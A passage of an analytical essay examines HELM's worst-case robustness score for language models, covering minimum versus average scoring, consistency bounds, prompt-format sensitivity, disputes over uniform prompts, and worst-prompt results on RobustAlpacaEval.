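An average is the right measure when you know how often each version of a question occurs and all errors matter equally. Suppose model X answers 90% of questions correctly when they are clean and 60% when they are misspelled, and the 60% are all among the 90%. Model Y answers the same 80% correctly in both forms. HELM takes the minimum for each question, so X scores 60% and Y scores 80%. But if only one query in ten contains misspellings, X answers $0.9\times0.90+0.1\times0.60=87\%$ of all queries correctly, and Y still answers 80%. Y answers more queries correctly only when more than a third of them contain misspellings.

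Wald's minimax rule has the same weakness, because a slightly better worst case can outweigh much better results everywhere else. According to *Minimax statistical procedure*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the approach is useful when there is no prior information about the true state but does not always lead to a reasonable conclusion.

The minimum is a better measure than the average when a second or third failure on the same question adds little to the harm of the first. High costs alone don't justify using it, because even if every error costs a million dollars, the expected bill is still proportional to the average error rate. For example, a pharmacy might let a chatbot handle a question about doses only if it answers correctly however customers type the question, and send all other questions to a pharmacist. The pharmacy needs to know how many questions the chatbot can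 handle, and the per-instance minimum measures this directly for the versions of each question tested.

Worst-case measures also make sense when users can't choose their wording. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in a second language, can't always retype a question without mistakes, and may be unable to tell that the answer was wrong. The most direct measure for such a person is the model's accuracy on text like theirs. The per-instance minimum gives a lower limit on that accuracy, as long as the test includes their style of writing. This limit holds for any mixture of the tested versions, which is useful when the mixture is unknown.

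HELM's designers were testing general-purpose models without assuming a particular product or group of users, so they had no frequencies to use as weights in an average. Weighting the original and altered versions equally would have implied that half of all queries look like HELM's altered copies, which is hardly realistic. Taking the minimum avoids the need to choose weights, but it also ignores them when they are known.

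Readers who know their users can recover some of this information, because HELM reports accuracy alongside robustness. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a robustness of 0.70 when tested on the original and one altered copy of each question, with every answer marked right or wrong. Its accuracy on the altered copies must be at least 0.70, and it can reach 0.90 only if the model also gets right the altered copies of the 20% of questions it missed in their original form. If one query in ten looks like the altered copies, the overall accuracy is between 0.79 and 0.81, so the ten-point gap between accuracy and robustness makes almost no difference for that use.

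The minimum also relies more than an average does on the alterations keeping the meaning. Putting text in lower case turns "US" into "us", and a misspelling can produce another real word. If one of three versions of a question no longer means the same thing, the model can lose a third of a point under an average and a whole point under a minimum. Disputed reference answers cause the same problem. In the BoolQ example about the *Fast & Furious* film, a model with a defensible reading gets zero for the pair.

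The premise about users is also weaker than it appears. Liang and colleagues restricted themselves to changes that are "both natural and relatively mild", and people do leave out capitals and misspell words. But HELM's recipe applies all its changes to the same text, including random double and triple spaces, and far fewer people type like that.

### A higher minimum does not always mean a more consistent model

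Because the minimum combines correctness with consistency, a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how much of the score accuracy alone determines. They consider $n$ pairs of items, each an original and an edited version, and a model that gets $a$ of the $2n$ items right. The number of pairs $c$ in which both answers are right must satisfy

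$$\max(0,\,a-n)\;\le\;c\;\le\;\lfloor a/2\rfloor .$$

The upper limit holds because each pair with both answers correct contains two of the $a$ correct answers. The lower limit holds because the $2n-a$ wrong answers can fall in at most $2n-a$ pairs, so at least $a-n$ pairs have both answers correct.

In their example with 100 pairs, one model gets 130 of the 200 items right, including both items in 45 pairs. Another gets 150 items right, including both items in 55 pairs. The second model is more accurate and has the higher minimum, so it is the better model to use. But if correct answers were spread at random among the items, 130 of them would produce about 42 complete pairs on average, and 150 about 56. The first model is therefore more consistent than chance would predict, and the second slightly less.

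Johnson and Marasović express this as relative consistency, the probability that a random arrangement of the same number of correct answers would produce no more complete pairs than the model did. It is 93.0% for the first model and 37.1% for the second. They also applied it to results from Gardner and colleagues. A model that analyzes grammar and one that answers reading questions had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the grammar model was correct on 55.3% of items and the reading model on 40.1%. Their relative consistencies were about 0% and 97.8%.

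The comparison with chance assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. Models tend to get easy questions right in both versions and hard ones wrong in both. This alone produces more complete pairs than a random arrangement would, so a high relative consistency is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. A very low relative consistency, like the grammar model's, is harder to attribute to differences in difficulty.

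### A worst case without a search

HELM takes the minimum over a small set of versions that its software creates before the model answers anything, so it does not search for the model's true worst case. That search would have taken too many queries. Liang and colleagues also left out tests of two other kinds of robustness. One is robustness to distribution shift, where a model is given a different type of text from what it learned from. Testing this would have required labeled groups of text and information about the training data. The other is robustness to people actively trying to make a model fail, which is difficult to test at HELM's scale.

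The HELM paper calls what it measures local robustness, a term that can mislead because most adversarial examples are also very close to the original. HELM differs from an adversarial attack in how it chooses the altered version. An attacker looks for one that defeats a particular model, while HELM's software applies the same rules to every model. HELM thus uses mild, untargeted alterations of the kind that Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged over, but scores a model by its worst result on each instance, as research on attacks does.

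Engstrom and colleagues show how much this difference can matter for images. They tested standard classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and on the larger ImageNet. They rotated the images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by about 10% of their width or height.

| Version of each image used for the score | CIFAR10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 76.0% |
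| One random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations on a grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

HELM's core score appears to use the original and one altered copy. That rule would give the CIFAR10 classifier a score between 53.6% and 60.9%, depending on how much the errors on the two versions overlap. The search over 775 combinations lowered its accuracy to 2.8%. These are image classifiers from 2017 facing fairly large rotations, so the gap could be much smaller for language models facing typos. Still, adding versions can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

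A worst-case score depends on how the tester searches for failures as well as on the model, and a more sophisticated search is not always better. Engstrom and colleagues also tried an attack that repeatedly adjusts the rotation and shift in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. It lowered CIFAR10 accuracy only to 62.7%, compared with 20.1% for ten random tries, because it kept getting stuck at settings that were only slightly harmful.

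HELM's score is an upper limit on a model's accuracy under the worst alteration that HELM's rules could produce. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which they say have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can prove a model has faults but not that it has none. Mądry and colleagues aim for more with their training method, since a network with a small enough loss under every allowed change is safe from all of them. HELM's score doesn't guarantee this even for typos, because a model that handles "teh" in the altered copy of a question may still fail when the user misspells a different word.

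## What did HELM find with this score, and what did the score miss?

In the 2022 results, the most accurate models usually also had the highest robustness scores. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first on accuracy, robustness and fairness across the core scenarios. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) ranked in the top three on all three measures, despite being a tenth the size of TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

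OpenAI and Anthropic had both used instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Liang and colleagues think this gave the two models a broad advantage. The evidence is thin, because the only other instruction-tuned models they tested were smaller ones from OpenAI. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, the public did not know how either company had done the tuning, so something else could explain the two models' lead.

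### Why accuracy and robustness were so strongly correlated

For each scenario, Liang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between pairs of metrics across all the models. This number runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario. Rank correlations gave similar results.

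The robustness result agreed with earlier research, which had found a similar straight-line relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The fairness result surprised the team because several earlier studies had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Those studies measured fairness differently and did not use few-shot prompting, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

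Liang and colleagues attribute the correlations partly to their own choice of measures. A model's robustness score is its accuracy minus whatever it loses on the altered versions. If models differ a lot in accuracy but only a little in how much they lose, the two scores have to be correlated. When the losses are unrelated to accuracy, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_D^2}},$$

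where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across models and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the losses. With invented values of 15 points for accuracy and 3 points for losses, the correlation is 0.98. Yet two equally accurate models in that group could still differ by five or six points in robustness. A strong correlation across 30 very unequal models is therefore poor evidence that accuracy can stand in for robustness when someone is choosing between two good ones. The question became a practical one in December 2023, when Liang and colleagues released HELM Lite without a robustness score.

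In the 2022 rankings, BLOOM, an open multilingual model, ranked considerably higher on robustness and fairness than on accuracy. Meta's OPT ranked above GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, on accuracy but below it on robustness. The differences in score may be small, because the rankings use mean win rates, which count how often a model beats others but not by how much.

A high robustness score also did not guarantee good calibration. On HellaSwag, more accurate models had larger calibration errors, with a correlation above 0.85, but on OpenBookQA, another common-sense test, they were better calibrated. Since robustness closely followed accuracy, the most robust model for a task like HellaSwag could be one whose stated confidence was less reliable.

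### Where models lost the most

In question answering, models typically lost 5 to 10 points to the typing changes and about as much to the fairness substitutions. Some other results were far outside this range. The last column of the table below is robustness divided by accuracy. For scenarios with right-or-wrong answers, this ratio is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct in every altered version.

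| Scenario | Alteration | Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Typing | GPT-NeoX | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96% |
| MS MARCO (regular) | Typing | Cohere's largest model | 33.1% | 25.3% | 76% |
| CivilComments | Typing | TNLG v2 | 60.1% | 40.9% | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | Typing | TNLG v2 | 72.6% | 38.9% | 54% |
| CivilComments, comments mentioning White people | Typing | OPT | 50.8% | 24.3% | 48% |
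| CivilComments, comments mentioning Black people | Typing | OPT | 51.3% | 8.8% | 17% |
| IMDB | Contrast sets | GLM | 95.6% | 86.9% | 91% |
| IMDB | Contrast sets | babbage | 52% | 8.6% | 17% |
| BoolQ | Contrast sets | GPT-J | 55% | 3.6% | 7% |

TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, but it lost almost 34 points there. Liang and colleagues highlight this drop in their main findings but don't explain it. The drop is also hard to reconcile with their detailed discussion of question answering, which reports no especially large losses among the most accurate models except on HellaSwag. Long passages give the software many words to misspell, but the other models also read altered passages, and most lost far less.

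The HellaSwag exception concerns the fairness substitutions. Cohere's largest model was 81.1% accurate, just behind text-davinci-002 at 81.5%, but its fairness score was 66%, compared with 70.3% for text-davinci-002. TNLG v2 was 1.2 points less accurate than Cohere's model but had a higher fairness score, 67.8%.

Small losses could also change the rankings when many models had similar scores. On the film reviews in IMDB, nine models had an accuracy of around 95%, and text-davinci-002 lost less than a point to typing changes. GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, lost 3.6 points, which moved it from second place on accuracy to outside the top ten on robustness.

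Losses also varied between models on RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks. GLM had an accuracy of 85.8% and lost 3.3 points to typing changes, while AI21 Labs' J1-Grande had an accuracy of 80% and lost nearly ten points. The fairness substitutions made little difference to most models, but they cut text-davinci-002's score from 66.7% to 40.0%. That model led overall on robustness and fairness, but it could still be a poor choice for a particular job.

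#### Edited reviews and passages

The contrast sets, whose edits change the right answer, revealed weaknesses that the typing changes did not. GLM, the most accurate model on IMDB, lost only 1.7 points to the typing changes but 8.7 points when people had edited the reviews to reverse their verdict. Every model's score dropped significantly on the BoolQ contrast set.

The lowest scores suggest that some models hardly responded to the edits. GPT-J, a small model from EleutherAI, scored 3.6% on BoolQ, and OpenAI's babbage scored 8.6% on IMDB. Random guessing would score about 25% if each original has one edited version. The most likely explanation is that the two models gave the same answer to both versions almost every time.

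Liang and colleagues conclude that automated alterations may underestimate how fragile models are. GLM lost 1.7 points under automated alterations and 8.7 on contrast sets, but HELM has contrast sets for only two of the 14 core scenarios with robustness scores. For the other 12, it measures only the loss from automated alterations.

#### Toxic comments

In CivilComments, models judge whether an online comment is toxic, and most did barely better than random guessing. Only four had an accuracy above 60%. One of these, text-davinci-002, dropped from 66.8% to 46.3% under the fairness substitutions.

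Each comment is labeled with the groups it mentions, so the team could compare results by group. OPT was about equally accurate on comments mentioning Black people and White people. After the typing changes, its accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and 24.3% on those mentioning White people, although chance accounts for part of both drops. Models were generally significantly less robust on comments mentioning Black people. Almost all were also more accurate and more robust on comments mentioning Christians than on those mentioning Muslims.

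These differences matter because websites use such classifiers to decide which comments to remove. If a classifier's output changes more easily with spelling and spacing when comments are about one group, people discussing that group face more arbitrary decisions. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this difference between comments about Black people and comments about White people.

### Changing the prompt instead of the question

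HELM's typing changes affect only the test instance. The instructions, the labels such as "Question:", the layout of the answer options and the choice of solved examples stay the same in every version. Liang and colleagues varied these separately, on only some of the models because of cost, and often found larger effects than the typos had.

#### The layout of multiple-choice questions

HELM compared three ways to present a multiple-choice question: one prompt per option (the separate method), a single exam-style prompt (the joint method), and a calibrated version of the separate method. The calibrated version corrects for how probable the model finds each option without the question, so that a common phrase isn't chosen just because it is common.

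| Method | OPT on HellaSwag | OPT on OpenBookQA | Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 79.1% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate, calibrated | 54.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint | 30.2% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, all six models in this test did best with the separate method and worst with the joint one. This makes sense because the options are endings to an unfinished passage, and language models learn to continue passages. The 49-point gap for OPT doesn't reflect layout alone, because the joint prompt contained five solved examples and the separate prompts contained none.

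On OpenBookQA, OPT and Anthropic's model scored within three points of each other with either separate method, but Anthropic's was almost 39 points ahead with the joint one. If each model uses its best method, the gap is 11 points. The same pattern generally held on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Five of the six models did best with the calibrated method and worst with the joint one, while Anthropic's did best with the joint one.

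If HELM had treated the three methods as versions of each question, OPT's robustness on HellaSwag could have been at most 30.2%, because a score that counts the worst result on each question can't exceed the accuracy on any one version.

#### Wording and solved examples

The team also varied the instructions and labels, in ways they describe as fairly arbitrary. No single wording was best for every model. With one variant, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with a source passage, while BLOOM's score fell from around 60% to 8.5%. GLM did best on all four scenarios tested when the prompt introduced the model as an expert AI assistant. The team suspects that some variants interacted badly with the way particular models split text into tokens.

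The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. Over three random draws, the typical gap between a model's best and worst result on a scenario was below three points for 24 of 28 models. NaturalQuestions with a source passage was again an exception, with a typical gap of 17 points. OpenAI's davinci had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on it with three different sets of five examples. Three draws are unlikely to include the best and worst possible sets, so the full range is probably wider.

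The researchers then varied the maximum number of examples from 0 to 16. All models clearly improved when given one example instead of none, and some had scored 0% with none. Further examples did not consistently help, though OPT, unusually, improved with every increase on three of the scenarios. On the news summaries of CNN/DailyMail, almost all models did better without examples, perhaps because the reference summaries are poor and misled them about what to write.

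Someone could defend leaving sensitivity to prompt format out of the robustness score. A company that builds a product on a model writes the prompt once and can test it thoroughly, but it can't control how its customers spell. On this view, sensitivity to typos is a lasting fault, while developers are responsible for fixing format problems before release.

That defense is hard to apply to HELM, which treats the whole prompt as something a user types. Users vary in how they lay out questions as well as how they spell, and if this variation is the reason for testing typos, it is equally a reason for testing layouts. HELM's robustness score is better understood as a measure of robustness to careless typing within one fixed prompt, which is much narrower than its name suggests.

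### Should every model get the same prompt?

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) criticized HELM for using the same prompt format with every model. Anthropic had trained its Claude models on text that labels each turn as the human's or the assistant's. Without these labels, Claude sometimes gives uncharacteristic answers, which makes standard metrics less trustworthy. HELM left the labels out for consistency across models, and Anthropic concluded that HELM "gives a misleading impression of Claude's performance".

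Anthropic also praised HELM, because the company only had to provide access to its models while outside experts chose the tests and interpreted the results. It complained that HELM could take months to test a new model, but attributed the delay to HELM being a volunteer effort at a university.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in higher scores, and it did not say how many points Claude lost because of the missing labels. Uniform prompts had not always hurt its models. In 2022, HELM used the joint method by default for MMLU and TruthfulQA, and that method generally worked best for Anthropic's earlier model and worst for the five others in the comparison. But the complaint is plausible. Anthropic reports that trivial changes to MMLU, such as writing an option as (1) instead of (A) or adding a space before the answer, can change accuracy by about 5%.

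The case for uniform prompts rests partly on the same evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue that because prompting affects scores so much, researchers have to hold it constant to know whether a difference in scores comes from the models. Liang and colleagues also want the industry to build models that respond well to plain language without "model-specific incantations", and they expect it to become desirable for different models to work well with the same prompts. A benchmark that tuned its prompts to each model would give developers less reason to work toward this.

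Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-choice results pose a "fundamental challenge" to standardizing tests fairly, and they recommend that developers declare how their models should be evaluated. Such declarations would largely address Anthropic's objection.

Their argument from user behavior is convincing for the wording of a question but not for labels that a model's own interface requires. Mai and Liang (2024) ran into this problem in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. Anthropic's programming interface rejected any prompt to Claude 2 that lacked the labels, so no customer could have sent it HELM's standard prompt. They added the labels for Claude 2. Claude 3 replied in full sentences when the test called for a single letter, so they added an instruction to "Answer with only a single letter." All the other models got the same prompts, and every model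 saw the same five examples for each subject.

Even with these changes, the Claude models scored below the figures that Anthropic had published.

| Model | Developer's MMLU score | HELM's MMLU score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Claude Instant | 73.4% | 68.8% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
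| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Gemma (7B) | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with the standard prompt, but its score fell about as much as those of the older Claude models, so Claude's labels can't be the only reason for such gaps. Another reason is that developers can choose prompting methods that raise their own scores. Mai and Liang cite a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's score under a special method, 90.04%, with GPT-4's score under ordinary five-example prompting. With ordinary prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4's published figure.

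More recent evidence also suggests that a fixed prompt can distort rankings. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used DSPy, software that builds and optimizes prompts automatically, to produce structured variants of HELM's standard prompts. Scores rose by 6% on average, and the order of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. Most of the benefit came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and more elaborate optimization added little.

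That result doesn't settle which ranking is right. A company willing to optimize its prompts should care about the optimized scores, while the fixed-prompt scores are closer to what someone gets from a plain question. Mai and Liang's approach seems a reasonable compromise for a public leaderboard. They allowed for what a model's interface or training required, kept everything else the same, and published every prompt so readers could check the exceptions.

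An unsuitable prompt can lead a model to misunderstand the format, which lowers its robustness score as well as its accuracy, because robustness can't exceed accuracy. A reader could then mistake the formatting problem for sensitivity to typos. Comparing the two scores helps, since a formatting problem should also lower accuracy on clean questions.

### Other limits of the score

The robustness score also leaves out every language except English and several kinds of failure that HELM's designers found too hard to measure. The examples in the last column are invented.

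| What the score leaves out | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|
| Text of a different type from the training data | A model handles news articles well but misreads hospital notes |
| Alterations chosen to defeat a particular model | One rare misspelling reverses a verdict that survives all the common ones |
| People deliberately trying to make a model fail | A user finds a misleading way to phrase a question |
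| Long answers, such as summaries | A typo in an article leads the model to invent a name in its summary |
| Languages other than English | A model copes with typos in English but not in Spanish |

Liang and colleagues tested only in English because most of the models were designed mainly for it. This affected the results. YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons on accuracy despite having 100 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be because much of its training text was in Russian. Since accuracy limits robustness, its robustness scores had to be low on the same scenarios, however well it handled typos in Russian.

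Extending the score to other languages would take more than translating the test questions. The recipe relies on English contractions and a list of common English misspellings, so each language would need its own list of typical mistakes. Converting text to lower case does nothing in Arabic or Chinese, which have no capital letters, and Chinese does not normally put spaces between words.

Even within English, HELM doesn't report separate results for native and non-native speakers, a gap that Liang and colleagues say should be filled. People writing in a second language make grammar and word-choice mistakes that HELM's perturbations don't imitate, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model handles text from some of the people who would benefit most from robustness.

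The results may not carry over to finished products. Companies often train a model further on their own data, and Liang and colleagues warn against assuming that the same trends would hold after such training or with optimized prompts. The owners of some commercial models could also update them at any time, so the scores apply only to the versions that HELM queried in 2022.

Liang and colleagues say it remains difficult to estimate when an alteration should appear in realistic text. Models would probably have lost more points if HELM had altered the text more heavily, so the typical drop of 5 to 10 points depends on the alteration settings as well as on the models.

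## How far does the score depend on the number of versions and on chance?

A worst-case score falls as a tester adds versions of each question, even if no version is harder than the others. It also falls if a model's answers vary at random, because it counts only the worst answer to each question, which may be wrong by chance. Either effect can make a model look fragile even when typos don't affect it, and some of HELM's 2022 results look different once you account for these effects.

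### Two versions

HELM's core experiments appear to use two versions of each question, the original and one altered copy. If every answer is either right or wrong, each question belongs to one of four groups. The letters below stand for the share of questions in each group, so they add up to 1.

| | Altered copy right | Altered copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | $a$ | $b$ |
| Original wrong | $c$ | $d$ |

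The model's accuracy is $A=a+b$ on the originals and $B=a+c$ on the altered copies. A question counts toward the robustness score $R$ only if the model gets both versions right, so

$$R=a=A-b.$$

Robustness is the standard accuracy, $A$, minus the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $b$. The share that go from wrong to right, $c$, does not raise robustness, but it would raise an average of the accuracies before and after the change, which equals $A+(c-b)/2$. If odd spacing turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the average still equals the standard accuracy, but robustness is ten points lower.

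Another way to write the score is

$$R=\frac{A+B}{2}-\frac{b+c}{2},$$

which is the average minus half the share of questions whose result changed. (For graded measures such as F1, replace $b+c$ with the average size of the change.) Anything that makes results differ between versions therefore lowers the score relative to the average, whether or not the alteration caused the difference.

A reader who knows only the two accuracies can still put limits on the score. It can't exceed either accuracy, because $a$ is part of both. And since the four shares add up to 1, $A+B-1=a-d$, which is at most $a$. So

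$$\max(0,\,A+B-1)\;\le\;R\;\le\;\min(A,B).$$

These limits are tight for a strong model. If a model has 95% accuracy on both versions, its score must be between 90% and 95%, whereas a model with 50% accuracy on both can score anywhere from 0% to 50%.

### More versions

With $K$ versions, the lower limit becomes the sum of the $K$ accuracies minus $K-1$, or zero if that is negative. This limit drops quickly as $K$ grows. A model with 90% accuracy on each of ten versions could in principle have a worst-case score of zero, because it could get a different tenth of the questions wrong on each version.

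The score depends on how much the failures on different versions overlap. If the answers to the $K$ versions are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the expected score is $p^K$. If the model fails the same questions in every version, the score stays at $p$. The three invented models below all have 90% accuracy on every version.

| Number of versions | Failures always on the same questions | 80% of questions always right, the rest right half the time | Failures independent |
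|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 11 | 90% | 80% | 31% |

The middle case is probably closest to real models, which find some questions easy and waver on others. If $q_i$ is the chance of a right answer to any one version of question $i$, and luck is independent between versions, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{K}.$$

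As $K$ grows, this approaches the share of questions that the model never gets wrong. A question that it gets right 99 times in 100 still contributes 0.90 with 11 versions, but only 0.37 with 100. (A low quantile, which some critics prefer to the minimum, would settle down instead.)

Scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable. If failures are independent, a model that is right on 90% of versions scores 81% on a two-version test, while a better model that is right on 95% scores 57% on an eleven-version test. The problem may arise even within HELM, whose fairness score draws on five kinds of substitution and may cover more versions than its robustness score. If so, a lower fairness score wouldn't show that the substitutions do more damage than typos.

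### Models that are guessing

On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, a model that can only guess gets about half the questions right, but its worst-case score depends entirely on how it guesses.

| Behavior | Standard accuracy | Score with typing changes | Score on contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh for each version | 50% | 25% | 25% |
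| Gives opposite answers to the two versions | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Typing changes don't change the correct answer, so a model that answers "yes" to everything keeps its full score of 50%. A model that always switches its answer between the two versions of a question gets only one of them right and scores zero. On contrast pairs, where the correct answer does change, the model that always switches scores higher. When accuracy is near chance, the worst-case score depends mostly on how often the output changes and very little on how well the model understands the text.

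If an alteration has no effect and the model's results differ between versions only at random, the expected score is the average of $q_i^K$, where $q_i$ is the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $K$ is the number of versions. This average can't be lower than $p^K$, where $p$ is the model's overall accuracy, because the curve $q^K$ bends upward and variation between questions can only raise the average. With two versions, this floor is the accuracy squared, and it also holds for graded scores between 0 and 1. If a score is well below the floor, chance alone can't explain it.

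The accuracies and robustness scores in the next table come from Liang and colleagues.

| Model and scenario | Accuracy | Accuracy squared | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, IMDB | 94.8% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| TNLG v2, NarrativeQA | 72.6% | 52.7% | 38.9% |
| TNLG v2, CivilComments | 60.1% | 36.1% | 40.9% |
| OPT, CivilComments, comments mentioning White people | 50.8% | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| OPT, CivilComments, comments mentioning Black people | 51.3% | 26.3% | 8.8% |

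Assuming two versions, TNLG v2's drop on NarrativeQA is too big to be due to chance. Its 19-point drop on CivilComments is slightly smaller than two independent attempts at the same accuracy would produce. That doesn't prove the drop was due to chance, because HELM set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. The typing changes probably altered many of the answers, but the model's predictions on this task were so uncertain that they were easy to alter.

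OPT scored 24.3% on comments mentioning White people, close to the 25.8% expected from coin tosses. If that test set contained 1,000 comments, HELM's usual cap, random error of a point or two would be enough to explain the difference.

The 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people is harder to explain, because it is far below the score for guessing. OPT may have slightly favored one label on the original comments and the other label on the copies with lower case and odd spacing. A model that outputs "True" for nearly every original and "False" for nearly every altered copy scores close to zero. Alternatively, OPT may have output something other than "True" or "False", which HELM counts as wrong. HELM may also have used more than two versions here, since Liang and colleagues describe one combined alteration for the core experiments but don't give the count for CivilComments separately. Guessing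 independently on each version at OPT's accuracy would give 13.5% with three versions and 6.9% with four.

The number of versions and chance don't explain all of the difference between the two groups. Subtracting robustness from accuracy gives the share of comments that OPT classified correctly at first and then got wrong after an alteration. That share was 42.5% for comments mentioning Black people and 26.5% for those mentioning White people, so OPT's output was less stable for comments mentioning Black people. But OPT was no better than chance at detecting toxicity in either group, so the gap is not evidence that it was better at detecting toxicity in one group's comments.

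OPT's 8.8% is also almost identical to the 8.6% that OpenAI's babbage scored on the IMDB contrast sets. But OPT probably scored low because it changed answers it should have kept, whereas babbage seems not to have changed its answer when it needed to.

### Eleven ways to ask for the same thing

Results on RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark built to measure how much a model's answer depends on phrasing, clearly show the effect of adding versions. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They started from TinyAlpacaEval, a small set of requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then checked every paraphrase and corrected it where necessary. The phrasings differed substantially, and turning one into another took about 72 word edits per 100 words.

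These requests have no single right answer, so GPT-4 Turbo judged each reply against one of its own. The score is the estimated probability that the tested model's reply wins, and 50 means it is as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Cao and colleagues took the lowest of the 11 scores for each request and averaged these over all requests. This is HELM's rule, applied to paraphrases instead of typos.

| Model | Original wording | Average of 11 | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 |
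|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 |

These models are long out of date, but the gaps are large. With a lucky choice of wording for every request, Llama-2-70B-chat would have beaten GPT-4 Turbo more often than not, and with an unlucky one it would have won less than a tenth of the time. In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat was asked to decide from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. It answered yes to the original request, scoring 0.9922 out of 1, but no to a paraphrase, scoring 0.0005.

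Cao and colleagues also calculated what Llama-2-70B-chat would have scored with fewer phrasings, averaging over every possible selection from the 11.

| Number of phrasings | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

The model and its replies are the same in every row, so the fall from 29.18 to 9.38 comes entirely from counting more phrasings. The 29.18 is the average over all 11 phrasings, so it differs from the 32.23 for the original wording. The curve flattens, which is why Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough, but the eleventh phrasing still lowered the score by 0.55 points. The 9.38 is therefore the score for 11 phrasings, not the lower bound on performance that they wanted to measure.

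The worst-case column also separates the models poorly. Five of the seven score between 4.22 and 5.44, and ChatGPT, one of these five, ranks third in this column but sixth on the original wording. Cao and colleagues left out error bars because they considered them less relevant to a benchmark of worst-case performance. They seem more relevant to me, because a minimum is more exposed to random error than an average is.

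#### Is there such a thing as a bad prompt?

Cao and colleagues found almost no sign that most models do badly on the same phrasings, as would be expected if some phrasings were simply confusing. They measured agreement between the models' rankings of the 11 phrasings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.238 across all seven models, which they describe as weak, and was higher within families of related models.

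That conclusion mostly reflects the number of models in each group. Random rankings by $k$ models give an average W of $1/k$, so two models with random rankings still get 0.5 on average. Groups of different sizes can be compared by converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of models, $(kW-1)/(k-1)$, which is zero on average for random rankings.

| Group | Models | Kendall's W | W for random rankings | Average rank correlation |
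|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama family | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| The 7B models of Llama, Gemma and Mistral | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| All models | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

In every comparison, models agreed on the worst phrasing slightly more often than expected by chance. The two Gemma models agreed no more often than unrelated models did. They had the same worst phrasing for 13% of requests, compared with the 9% expected from a random choice among 11.

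Cao and colleagues also tried to predict the worst phrasing from the probability the model assigned to the prompt and from the model's internal activations, but neither helped much. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat two phrasings and asked which would get the better reply, it chose correctly 53% of the time.

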